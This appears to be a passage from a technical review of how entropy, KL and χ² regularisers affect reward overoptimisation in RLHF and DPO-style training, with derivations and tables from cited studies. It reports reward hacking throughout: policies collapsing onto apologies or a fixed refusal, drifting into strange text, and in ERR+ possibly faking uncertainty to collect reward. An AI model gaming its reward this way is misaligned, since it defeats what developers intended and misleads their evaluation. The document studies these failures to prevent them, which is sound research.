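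*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) also uses entropy in a more targeted way. It found that entropy is higher at words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however". Its method adds a capped entropy term to each token's advantage but doesn't differentiate that term, so training gives more weight to tokens where the model is uncertain without directly pushing it towards randomness.

Practice on the KL penalty is divided. Cui and colleagues write that most recent reasoning work leaves out both regularisers. Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, keep a KL penalty towards the base model and add a separate reward for variety. They give the model a strategy number $z$ with each question and reward it when the response depends on that number:

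$$I(y; z \mid x) = H(y \mid x) - H(y \mid x, z).$$

The first term favours variety across strategies, and the second favours consistency within each one, so random text gains nothing. On school mathematics problems, the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeded rose by about 3% for Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, with no loss of single-attempt accuracy, but a third model got worse.

In the review *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Taricco (2026) points out that entropy regularisation means different things in different settings. In all of these reasoning experiments, entropy is meant to help the model find correct answers. When an entropy bonus fails there, it fails to improve exploration, which is a different purpose from protecting against a faulty reward model.

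### Rewarding low entropy

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used low entropy as the entire reward and gave the model no information about which answers were right. In one version, the reward for a response was $\log\pi(y \mid x)$, its log-probability under the current policy. This is Çağatan and Akgün's entropy penalty without the reward model or the division by length. Another version summed the entropy of the next-token distribution over all steps.

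The second version raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on five mathematics tests from 24.9% to 42.9%. Training with RLOO and GRPO on the same questions, with checked answers, raised it to 43.9% and 42.1%. The method works when the model is more often right on questions where it is confident, because training then strengthens answers that were already good.

The gains mostly disappear when a model's confidence is a poor guide to the quality of its answers. Llama-3.1-8B's average score on the same five tests rose from 19.6% to 19.9%, compared with 25.6% for RLOO with checked answers. On a task of predicting an individual's values from earlier statements, Qwen's accuracy rose only from 65.9% to between 66.0% and 66.3%. Predicting values is closer to RLHF than mathematics is, because people's preferences vary and a confident answer isn't necessarily a good one.

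Low entropy is also a reward that a policy can satisfy perfectly by always writing one response, right or wrong. Agarwal and colleagues used two safeguards, early stopping on a validation set and a small KL penalty with $\beta = 0.001$. For the log-probability version, the penalised objective is

$$-H(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -(1-\beta)H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

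As with the entropy penalty, the optimal policy always gives the same response. All such policies have zero entropy and differ only in the last term, which is highest for the policy that always gives the reference policy's most probable response. Even a tiny KL penalty therefore determines which response a fully trained policy gives, although it has hardly any influence during a short run.

Two other papers report similar gains. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* minimises entropy over the meanings of answers instead of their wording, and raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on mathematics tests from 33.7% to 51.6%. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports improvements across several model families. It adds that Qwen's mathematics models often score at or near zero before training because they don't follow instructions well, which makes their gains look especially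 large.

Rewarding higher entropy can also help. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* discusses an experiment in which a bonus for higher entropy, with no reward for correct answers, improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 27.4% on a mathematics test. Agarwal and colleagues note that this kind of training eventually collapses, while theirs converges.

If raising and lowering entropy can both improve models from the same family, the early gains probably depend little on the amount of entropy. Both kinds of training may bring out abilities the model already had, for example by getting it to finish its answers in the expected format. The same caution applies to the 1B Pythia run that Çağatan and Akgün stabilised with an entropy penalty.

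### Templates and strange text

Reports of models hacking a learned reward model fall into two broad patterns. In the first, the policy settles on a template. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy produced more and more apologies until training collapsed. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes an offline version in which probability concentrates on a few safe but unhelpful responses.

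In the second pattern, the policy drifts into text that the reference policy would almost never write, such as the summaries without spaces between words in the open reproduction of OpenAI's work. Such improbable text is not always varied. The policy that answered every passage with the same nonsense string about "easily easily easily" showed both patterns.

Suppose that a policy writes hacks with probability $p$ and ordinary responses otherwise. If the two kinds don't overlap, its entropy is exactly

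$$H = h(p) + p\,H_{\text{hack}} + (1-p)\,H_{\text{ordinary}},$$

where $h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ is never more than 0.69 nats. If ordinary responses have 40 nats of entropy and the hack is one fixed string, a policy that hacks half the time has 20.7 nats. If the hacks are a varied family with 60 nats, it has 50.7. For whole responses, then, the direction depends almost entirely on whether the hacks are more or less varied than ordinary text.

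Entropy at a single word position can rise and then fall during the same hack. If the probability of the first word of an apology goes from 1% to 50% and then to 99%, the entropy of whether that word comes next goes from 0.06 nats to 0.69 and back to 0.06. A rise in entropy when overoptimisation begins could therefore precede a collapse onto a template.

The two patterns also require different regularisers. The next table assumes that ordinary replies have 100 nats of entropy and that the policy has switched completely to the hack. The reference policy gives the fixed refusal 1% of the time and opens with an apology 5% of the time. The strange text has an average log-probability of −150 under the policy and −400 under the reference policy.

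| Hack | KL divergence | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| The same refusal to every request | 4.6 | −99 |
| An apology, then an ordinary varied reply | 3.0 | −0.2 |
| Strange but varied text | 250 | +50 |

The refusal is the strongest example in favour of an entropy bonus. The reference policy already writes it fairly often, so the KL penalty on it is small, while the entropy bonus falls by 99 nats. Even the weak bonus in Çağatan and Akgün's study could have helped against the refusal. If ordinary replies have one nat of entropy per token, their largest coefficient would lower the refusal's score by 0.5 points relative to ordinary replies, compared with 0.23 points for their KL penalty.

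The entropy bonus hardly changes when a template covers only the opening of a reply, because the rest stays varied. If the hack produces strange text, the bonus encourages it. The KL penalty protects more reliably when a developer can't predict which hacks a reward model will score highly, though a weak penalty would still allow a common refusal.

### Which studies tracked entropy during hacking?

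| Study | What the reward got wrong | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Çağatan and Akgün | Overrated poor summaries | Entropy bonus during training | Rose in overoptimised runs |
| Miao and colleagues | Overrated refusals, padding and repetition | Energy loss and relevance to the prompt | Energy loss rose, relevance fell |
| *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* | Overrated apologies | Similarity of hidden states | Hacked responses differed from normal ones |
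| Cui and colleagues | Nothing, since programs checked the answers | Entropy | Fell |

Only the Pythia study in this table combines a faulty learned reward with a record of entropy. In a related experiment, *ERR+* (2026) rewards a reasoning model for drops in entropy on the way to a correct answer. The model could cheat by making itself artificially uncertain and then collecting the reward for becoming certain again. To check for this, the researchers compared the sum of all rises in entropy with the sum of the rewarded drops. The ratio stayed near 1.0 throughout training, and entropy changed direction less and less often.

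The ratio is weaker evidence than it looks. Over a whole response, the total rise in entropy minus the total fall equals the final entropy minus the initial entropy. That difference is small compared with the total movement, so the total rise and total fall are nearly equal. If most falls count as rewarded drops, the ratio will be close to 1 whether or not the model cheats. The decline in how often entropy changes direction is more convincing, because repeatedly inflating uncertainty and then reducing it would have caused more changes.

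Repetition is another failure that entropy alone may not identify. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studied students trained on their own responses, with a larger teacher model supplying the reward. For one Qwen3-4B student, the teacher's signal favoured worse responses before training began, and training then collapsed into severe repetition. The student recovered when the pathological responses were left out of the updates. Repeated text is usually easy to predict, so its entropy per token is probably low, as it is for a model that has become confidently correct. Low entropy alone would therefore not distinguish the two cases, although *What Broke & Why* treats entropy as the key indicator of a run's stability.

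Deliberately changing entropy is a stronger test than recording it. Ziegler and colleagues changed it in a small experiment with a learned reward, where an entropy bonus turned a low-entropy hack into a high-entropy one with the same score.

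## Why does an entropy-based objective work on fixed preference data?

Entropy regularisation did badly when the Pythia policies trained online, but the same idea seems to work on fixed preference data. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) introduced *SimPO*, which trains on recorded comparisons without a reference policy. It beat DPO on two chat benchmarks with every model they tried. Çağatan and Akgün later derived the core of SimPO from maximum entropy RL.

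The offline and online results differ less than they appear to. On the one Pythia model with both kinds of run, SimPO and the online entropy bonus overoptimised at the same learning rate, and lowering the rate fixed the problem in both. Offline methods overoptimise even with a reference policy in the loss, so fixed data alone do not prevent it.

### From DPO to a loss without a reference policy

DPO begins with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues solve it for the reward:

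$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

$Z$ is far too long a sum to compute, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z$ cancels. Putting the policy being trained in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss for a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

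Minimising this over the recorded comparisons trains the policy directly, with no separate reward model and no sampling.

Çağatan and Akgün take the same steps with an entropy bonus. The reward is now $r = \alpha\log\pi^* + \alpha\log Z$, and $Z$ cancels again, which leaves

$$-\log\sigma\big(\alpha\log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \alpha\log\pi(y_l \mid x)\big).$$

The reference policy has gone, and a response's own log-probability plays the part of its reward.

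With enough comparisons of every possible response, training on this loss would produce the closed-form entropy-regularised policy, which gives nonsense and prose the same starting weight. The derivation therefore can't explain why SimPO does well. The explanation must come from what SimPO adds to this loss, from the data, or from how training proceeds before it reaches the optimum.

### What SimPO adds to the derived loss

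The full SimPO loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

SimPO divides each log-probability by the response's length in tokens and subtracts a constant $\gamma$, the target margin. Neither change follows from the derivation above. In the first version of their paper, Çağatan and Akgün presented length normalisation as an adaptive temperature, $\alpha = \beta/|y|$. But $\alpha\log Z$ then differs between responses of different lengths and no longer cancels. In the revised version, they call both changes post-hoc.

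Length normalisation can be almost rescued by starting from a different objective. Suppose the entropy term has weight $\beta/|y|$ from the outset, as it did in the online runs. Setting the derivative of that objective to zero gives

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\big(\log\pi^*(y \mid x) + 1\big) + \lambda(x),$$

where $\lambda$ is the same for every response to a prompt. It cancels, and the only leftover is $\beta/|y_w| - \beta/|y_l|$. With $\beta = 2$ and responses of 200 and 300 tokens, that is about 0.003 points, whereas Meng and colleagues used margins between 0.3 and 1.6. Without its margin, SimPO is therefore very nearly the offline counterpart of the objective that failed online.

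No such repair works for the margin. If two responses have the same average log-probability and $\gamma = 1$, the formula gives each a 27% chance of beating the other, but these chances should add up to 100%. The margin is a training device that keeps pushing the winner and loser apart even after the model ranks them correctly.

Meng and colleagues tested what each change contributes. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares a model's answers to 805 questions with its own. "Base" policies started from a model fine-tuned on open data, and "Instruct" policies from an off-the-shelf chat model.

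| Version | Mistral-7B Base | Mistral-7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4% | 17.1% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| SimPO with $\gamma = 0$ | 16.8% | 30.9% |

Length normalisation matters most. Without it, SimPO performed worse than DPO and produced long, repetitive text. Each extra token lowers a response's total log-probability, so when the preferred response is longer, training has to inflate the probability of long text to rank that response first. The correlation between response length and average log-probability was 0.82 without length normalisation and 0.34 with it.

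This result weakens the link between SimPO's success and maximum entropy RL. The loss that follows from a constant $\alpha$ has no length normalisation, and the version of SimPO closest to it performed worst in the table. That version still improved on the starting model, but its results would not have justified dropping the reference policy.

### Can a constant margin replace the reference policy?

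Çağatan and Akgün suggest that, in offline training, the margin serves the same purpose as the reference policy in DPO. The reference policy contributes one term to DPO's loss, $-\beta\log\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big)$. They expected this term to be small because both responses come from the reference policy or a similar one. In a DPO run with Pythia 1B, the batch averages of the log-ratio stayed within a fairly narrow range. If the term is nearly constant, a constant margin could replace it.

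DPO's gradient makes the idea plausible. For one pair it is

$$-\beta\,w\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l)\big), \qquad w = \sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big),$$

where $\hat r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The reference policy appears only in the weight $w$. It affects how hard a pair pushes the policy and when the pushing fades, but the direction is always towards the winner and away from the loser. SimPO's margin also affects only the weight.

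The evidence for the substitution is weak, though, because the batch average can be stable even when individual pairs differ widely. If the log-ratio had a standard deviation of 20 nats across pairs, its average over a batch of 64 would have a standard deviation of only 2.5 nats. A constant margin discards this variation between pairs, which a reference policy would capture.

The margins that work well are also too large to be a substitute for a small reference term. For the Llama-3-8B Base model, Meng and colleagues used $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$. For two 200-token responses, these settings have the same effect as a reference policy that gives every winner a log-probability 100 nats higher than the loser's. Two samples from the same model are very unlikely to differ by that much in the same direction every time.

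The ablation also counts against the explanation, because SimPO beat DPO on both Mistral models without a margin. The margin improves SimPO's results, but it can't be what stops SimPO from collapsing.

At the start of training, DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5, because the policy and the reference are identical. SimPO has no reference policy and gives harder pairs more weight. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, it gives a weight of 0.27 to a pair whose winner is already one nat per token more probable, and 0.88 to a pair whose loser is half a nat per token more probable. This contradicts the related suggestion that methods without a reference policy are vulnerable because they treat easy and hard pairs alike. However, SimPO keeps no record of where the policy started, so its weights can't reflect how far the policy has since moved.

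### SimPO on the Pythia summarisation task

Çağatan and Akgün also trained Pythia 1B offline with SimPO, on the Reddit summaries from their online experiments. They deliberately chose a small model and an easy task to see whether SimPO would still work under less favourable conditions than in the original paper.

| Learning rate | Margins tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 | Overoptimised at every margin, and worse at larger ones |
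| $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 | Trained well |

At the higher rate, the log-probabilities of the recorded summaries fell steeply. Length normalisation is one way this can happen. If the winner has 53 tokens, the loser has 32, and both lose 50 nats of log-probability, then with $\beta = 2$ the winner's score drops by 1.9 points and the loser's by 3.1. The gap between them grows by 1.2 points even though both summaries have become far less likely. A larger margin increases the pressure to widen the gap, whether in this way or another.

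These runs make the offline result less puzzling, because lowering the learning rate had also stabilised the same model online. Online and offline training take different steps, so the same learning rate may change the model by different amounts, but these runs give no evidence that the 1B model is much more stable offline.

The remaining asymmetry is that the 2.8B model collapsed online even at $5 \times 10^{-8}$. Çağatan and Akgün did not train that model with SimPO, so we don't know whether it would have collapsed offline too. SimPO's best results come from other, stronger models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, trained on varied chat data.

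Çağatan and Akgün say that DPO works at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which would make the reference policy the safer choice. But an earlier study of DPO on the same task found problems with Pythia 1B at half that learning rate, although it used a different optimiser.

### Fixed data do not prevent overoptimisation

That study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, covers DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use the same log-ratios but replace $-\log\sigma(z)$ with $(z-1)^2$ and $\max(0, 1-z)$ respectively. All three include the reference policy. The team trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven values of $\beta$ for each method. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset at four points during a single pass through the data and again at the end.

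The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, as the gold reward did in Gao and colleagues' online runs. With weak regularisation, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse, even before any pair was repeated. The 1B model moved furthest from its reference policy and overoptimised almost immediately. IPO was less prone to overoptimisation and showed little or none at 6.9B. The same trend appeared with Gemma2-2b, a newer model, on the Anthropic-HH conversations.

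Gao and colleagues' formula for the gold reward fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well, so the results are stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall as the KL divergence grows than that this particular formula is right. The training statistics were not useful for predicting the fall. For DPO and SLiC, models that ranked more of the recorded pairs correctly did not write better summaries.

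Offline training has no reward model to exploit, so the decline must have another cause. According to the paper, the preference pairs leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy. Two people compare the first two and disagree about which is better, and the third never appears in the data. DPO's loss is then lowest whenever the first two responses are equally likely. This is true of a policy that splits its output evenly between them, but also of one that gives nearly all its probability to the third and splits the rest evenly between the first two.

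The researchers checked this by training a small network to generate sequences of three choices, using three demonstrations and one preference. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability onto sequences that were not in the data, while the probability of the sequences in the data tended to fall.

The reference-free loss also doesn't constrain the total probability of other responses. If the winner and the loser are equally long, the loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose both start at 10%, and training lowers the winner to 1% and the loser to 0.01%. The loss falls, but the total probability of other responses rises from 80% to about 99%.

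### Why DPO's built-in penalty fades

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain why the KL penalty behind DPO doesn't prevent this. Let $\rho$ be the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's. Near the start of training, where $\rho$ is small, the DPO loss is approximately

$$\log 2 - \frac{\beta}{2}\rho + \frac{\beta^2}{8}\rho^2.$$

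The middle term raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, and the squared term limits how far both probabilities move. If the current policy had just generated both responses, the gradient of the squared term would point in the same direction as that of a KL penalty. With fixed data, this holds only while the policy is close to the reference. Once the policy has moved away, the squared term constrains only the responses in the dataset, and it can lower the probability of both the winner and the loser.

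In a simulation with four possible responses, the two gradients agreed well at large $\beta$, but agreement dropped quickly at small $\beta$, where the gradients sometimes pointed in opposing directions.

The same calculation helps to explain SimPO, which has no reference policy. If we ignore its length normalisation and margin, $\rho$ is $\log\pi(y_w) - \log\pi(y_l)$. On fresh samples, the squared term has the gradient of an entropy bonus. On recorded pairs, most of that entropy regularisation disappears, and the term only keeps the winner's probability from moving too far from the loser's. An online entropy bonus rewards whatever unlikely text the policy produces, but SimPO never rewards random text because none appears in the pairs. Offline training also can't reinforce a response that a reward model overrates, because it never samples one.

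This does not mean that offline training is safer in general. Nguyen and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Yunhao Tang and others in which both online and offline training overoptimised, and the offline methods deteriorated more. Differences in data coverage and quality did not convincingly explain the gap. When Nguyen and colleagues ran their own tests with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a gold reward model, most offline methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the data at $\beta = 0.01$ and then declined.

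Two methods held up better. One was χPO, which adds a stronger divergence to DPO's penalty, although Çağatan and Akgün could not reproduce its reported benefits. The other was Nguyen and colleagues' own method, which weights each pair by how likely the current policy is to write it, compared with the reference. These weights shrank during training, so the updates became smaller and the run effectively stopped at about 30 nats.

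A recent result from a very different task also favours online training. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), DPO became unstable at low $\beta$, while GRPO, trained online without a KL penalty, always produced correctly formatted output. However, a policy could format its output correctly and still hack its reward in other ways.

### Which stabilisers have evidence behind them?

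Meng and colleagues credit SimPO's stability to a small learning rate, preference data from many domains, and the robustness of large language models. The Pythia 1B runs directly support the role of the learning rate, since changing it turned failure into success at every margin from 0 to 1. But no single rate is safe for every model. Meng and colleagues trained the Llama-3-8B Instruct model at $10^{-6}$, the rate at which Pythia 1B failed, and got their best result among the Mistral and Llama models.

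That difference could come from the stronger model, the more varied data or both. The DPO-style runs support the stronger model as an explanation, since larger Pythia models overoptimised less on identical data. The role of data variety remains a conjecture, because none of these experiments varied the data while holding the model fixed. The idea that the margin substitutes for the reference policy is also a conjecture, and the Pythia runs count against it. Good evidence supports length normalisation as a remedy for long, repetitive answers, but it did not stop the 1B model from failing at the higher learning rate.

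There is limited evidence on how far SimPO policies move from their starting point. Meng and colleagues report a fairly small KL divergence, but they measured it on the winning responses in held-out data. A policy could leave the probability of each token in those responses almost unchanged and still behave differently where the data don't cover. They saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, but they acknowledge that SimPO could in principle lead to reward hacking because nothing ties it to a reference policy.

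The most informative next experiment would be to train the 2.8B Pythia model offline with SimPO and measure the KL divergence on its own summaries. If the model collapsed, the contrast between offline and online training would largely disappear. If it trained well at a learning rate where the online run failed, there would be more reason than there is now to attribute the offline success to the fixed data.

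## What works better than either term alone?

Entropy regularisation works best when added to an anchor such as the reference policy. It then makes the policy's answers more varied, but there is no good evidence that it reduces reward hacking. There is better evidence that penalties which rise more steeply than KL divergence on unusual text reduce hacking, though in online RLHF their measured advantage over a well-tuned KL penalty is small. Other recent methods move the anchor during training, or keep the policy close to the reward model's training data instead of the starting model.

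### Giving entropy its own weight

A KL penalty gives equal weight to entropy and to text that the reference policy finds probable. Slocum and colleagues separate the two in a method called Soft Preference Learning, which maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Setting $\alpha = \beta$ gives the ordinary KL penalty, and setting $\beta = 0$ gives a pure entropy bonus. Treating $r + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the reward in the entropy-regularised solution gives the best policy:

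$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}.$$

The aim is to stop training from exaggerating majority preferences. In the earlier example, an answer that 80% of raters preferred appeared 99.9999% of the time at $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is $\log 4$, so the trained policy favours the majority answer by odds of $4^{1/\alpha}$ to 1. That answer's share falls to 94% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and to 80% at $\alpha = 1$, which matches its share among raters.

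The formula also equals the KL-regularised policy raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$ and rescaled to sum to 1, so the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ acts as a temperature for whole responses. Ordinary temperature sampling flattens the distribution one token at a time, and a single bizarre token can ruin the rest of the response. When Slocum and colleagues asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor, the output of a DPO model sampled at temperature 1.4 degenerated into fragments of code, while the output of a model trained with Soft Preference Learning at $\alpha/\beta = 2$ stayed readable.

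Training Mistral-7B offline on Anthropic-HH with a DPO-style loss gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO with temperature sampling. This held for all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures. On the hardest school mathematics problems, the method beat standard DPO by 10% with 128 attempts per problem, and it matched DPO's 128-attempt result with only 84. Standard DPO was better on easy and medium problems.

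None of this measures reward hacking. One of the quality scores came from a separate reward model, but it was trained on the same preference data and could share the same flaws. The formula also gives little reason to expect protection, because the log-odds between a good response and a hack are

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{good})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{hack})} + r(\text{good}) - r(\text{hack})\right].$$

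Changing $\alpha$ makes the preference stronger or weaker but never reverses it. In the worked example with good responses, rare hacks and nonsense, the crossover stays at $\beta \approx 0.146$ for every $\alpha$.

| $\alpha$ (entropy) | $\beta$ (cross-entropy) | Good | Hacks | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0.0005% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 53.6% | 8.4% | 38.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2% | 99.8% | under 0.001% |
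| 0.2 | 0.1 | 4.1% | 95.9% | 0.02% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | over 99.99% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

Adding entropy does harm when the anchor to the reference policy is already strong enough, and barely helps when the anchor is too weak. Giving the cross-entropy term more weight removes the hacks, but also concentrates the trained policy on what the reference policy already favours.

The experiments suggest that an anchor makes a strong entropy term safer. Slocum and colleagues raised $\alpha$ to 1.1 points per nat, over 100 times the strongest bonus in the Pythia runs, and the output never became mostly nonsense. Offline training never rewards random text, however, so an entropy term this strong might do more harm in an online run.

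### A penalty based on coverage

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak for the errors it is meant to control. They measure how well the reference policy covers another policy by

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

which is 1 when the two are identical. Apart from constants, it is the χ² divergence, which also appeared in Tang, Chen and He's bound on reward error.

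A simplified version of their argument starts from the same kind of bound. If a reward model has a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference policy's responses, its average error on the new policy's responses is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$. If training subtracts a penalty of $\beta C$, then

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C} - \beta C \le \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}$$

for every policy. The penalised score can therefore overstate the true reward only by a fixed amount, however far the policy moves. A KL penalty gives no such limit, because KL divergence is at most $\log C$ and eventually falls behind $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$.

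The trained policy can then compete with any policy that the reference covers well. If that competitor has coverage $C^*$, the trained policy's true reward is lower by at most

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C^*} + \beta C^* + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta},$$

which is $2\varepsilon\sqrt{C^*}$ at the best $\beta$. For DPO, the corresponding guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent. The full theorem contains a factor of $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the range of rewards. With a range of 5 points that factor is about 22,000, so the theorem is more useful for comparing methods than for choosing a coefficient.

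Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses $\log z$, with $z = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, χPO uses $z + \log z$. This corresponds to adding a χ² penalty to the KL penalty, and the best policy satisfies

$$\beta(z + \log z) = r(y) - \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. When $z$ is large, it grows in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. No response can become more than roughly $1 + R/\beta$ times as likely as under the reference policy, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ for the KL penalty. The difference is dramatic in the worked example.

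| $\beta$ | Share of hacks, KL penalty | Share of hacks, χ² plus KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.4% | 0.0009% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 0.002% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | 0.02% |

The same cap applies to a brilliant answer that the reference policy writes once in a million tries, so a χ² penalty also prevents more of the possible improvement. This limitation is severe for long text, since $C$ is at least 22,000 for a policy 10 nats from its reference. Allowing that much change requires a tiny $\beta$, which raises the error limit $\varepsilon^2/4\beta$.

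Huang, Zhan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a dataset of $n$ comparisons. A safe response, worth 0.5 points, makes up half of the reference policy's output. Two other responses, one worth 1 point and the other worth nothing, each have a probability of $1/2n$. In about 14% of datasets neither of these two appears, so the reward model may swap their scores. If it does, with $n = 10{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a KL-regularised policy would write the worthless response 69% of the time, compared with 0.05% for the combined penalty. Raising $\beta$ to 0.1 cuts the KL-regularised policy's rate to 1.5%, so tuning $\beta$ is enough in this simple case. The paper uses a more complex example to show that tuning is not always enough.

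### Does χPO work in practice?

The paper's experiment trained Pythia 1B offline on the Reddit summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge and three seeds per setting.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

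DPO and χPO perform indistinguishably at the usual setting of $\beta = 0.05$ and one training pass. χPO does better when training is too long or the penalty is too weak, which is where overoptimisation occurs. Part of that advantage comes from stronger regularisation at the same $\beta$, since the χPO policies stayed much closer to the reference in KL divergence. Even so, DPO's best result in the table is no better than χPO's, and χPO is far less sensitive to $\beta$.

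χPO also held up well in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, while Çağatan and Akgün, who could not reproduce its benefits, give no details of what they tried. The benefit is plausible, but it may depend on details of the training set-up.

### Correlated proxies and online training

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) tests χ² penalties online and first defines reward hacking. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on behaviour from a base policy, which in RLHF is the reference policy. Hacking occurs when optimising that proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys when people drive normally. Self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind them never got on.

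Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking is a stricter test than whether the true reward has passed its peak. A policy whose true reward rises from 1.8 to 2.0 and then falls to 1.95 has started to overoptimise, but it has not hacked its reward under this definition.

Their main theorem bounds the true reward from below. Let $\kappa$ be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the reference policy. Let $P$ and $G$ be the policy's gains over the reference in proxy reward and true reward, each in standard deviations. Then

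$$G \ge \frac{1}{\kappa}\left(P - \sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = C - 1.$$

In the worked example, the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.99998 because the reference policy almost never writes a hack. A policy that writes only hacks still gains 3.67 standard deviations of proxy reward and loses 3 standard deviations of true reward. Its χ² divergence is about a million, and the bound exactly equals that loss. For a policy that writes only good responses, the bound guarantees almost all of its gain in true reward. Maximising the right-hand side of the bound would therefore pick the good responses.

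The bound soon becomes uninformative as the reward model gets less accurate. If the correlation is 0.9 and the policy is 10 nats from the reference, the proxy reward would have to rise by about 65 standard deviations to guarantee any improvement. The best penalty strength in the theorem also depends on $\kappa$, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true reward. In the experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of coefficients and reported the best.

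Their RLHF test used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy, with five seeds.

| Training | Median true reward | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 16.37 | 0.00 |
| No regulariser | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| χ² penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Both penalties prevented hacking in the experiment, which measured it directly. The χ² penalty's lead of 0.13 is smaller than the KL penalty's variation between seeds. The χ² penalty's steadier results and wider range of workable coefficients are better reasons to use it, particularly since a developer can rarely tune against the true reward. A steeper penalty should also help more when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed.

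For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising changes in the situations a policy reaches, as well as in the actions it chooses. In a simulation of insulin treatment, small changes to each dose added up to dangerous glucose levels. The best penalties on actions scored about −73,000 to −75,000, no better than the base policy's −72,600, while a χ² penalty on both situations and actions scored −47,600. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent when a model writes a single response, but the difference could matter for language models that act as agents.

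### Balancing the starting model against the latest policy

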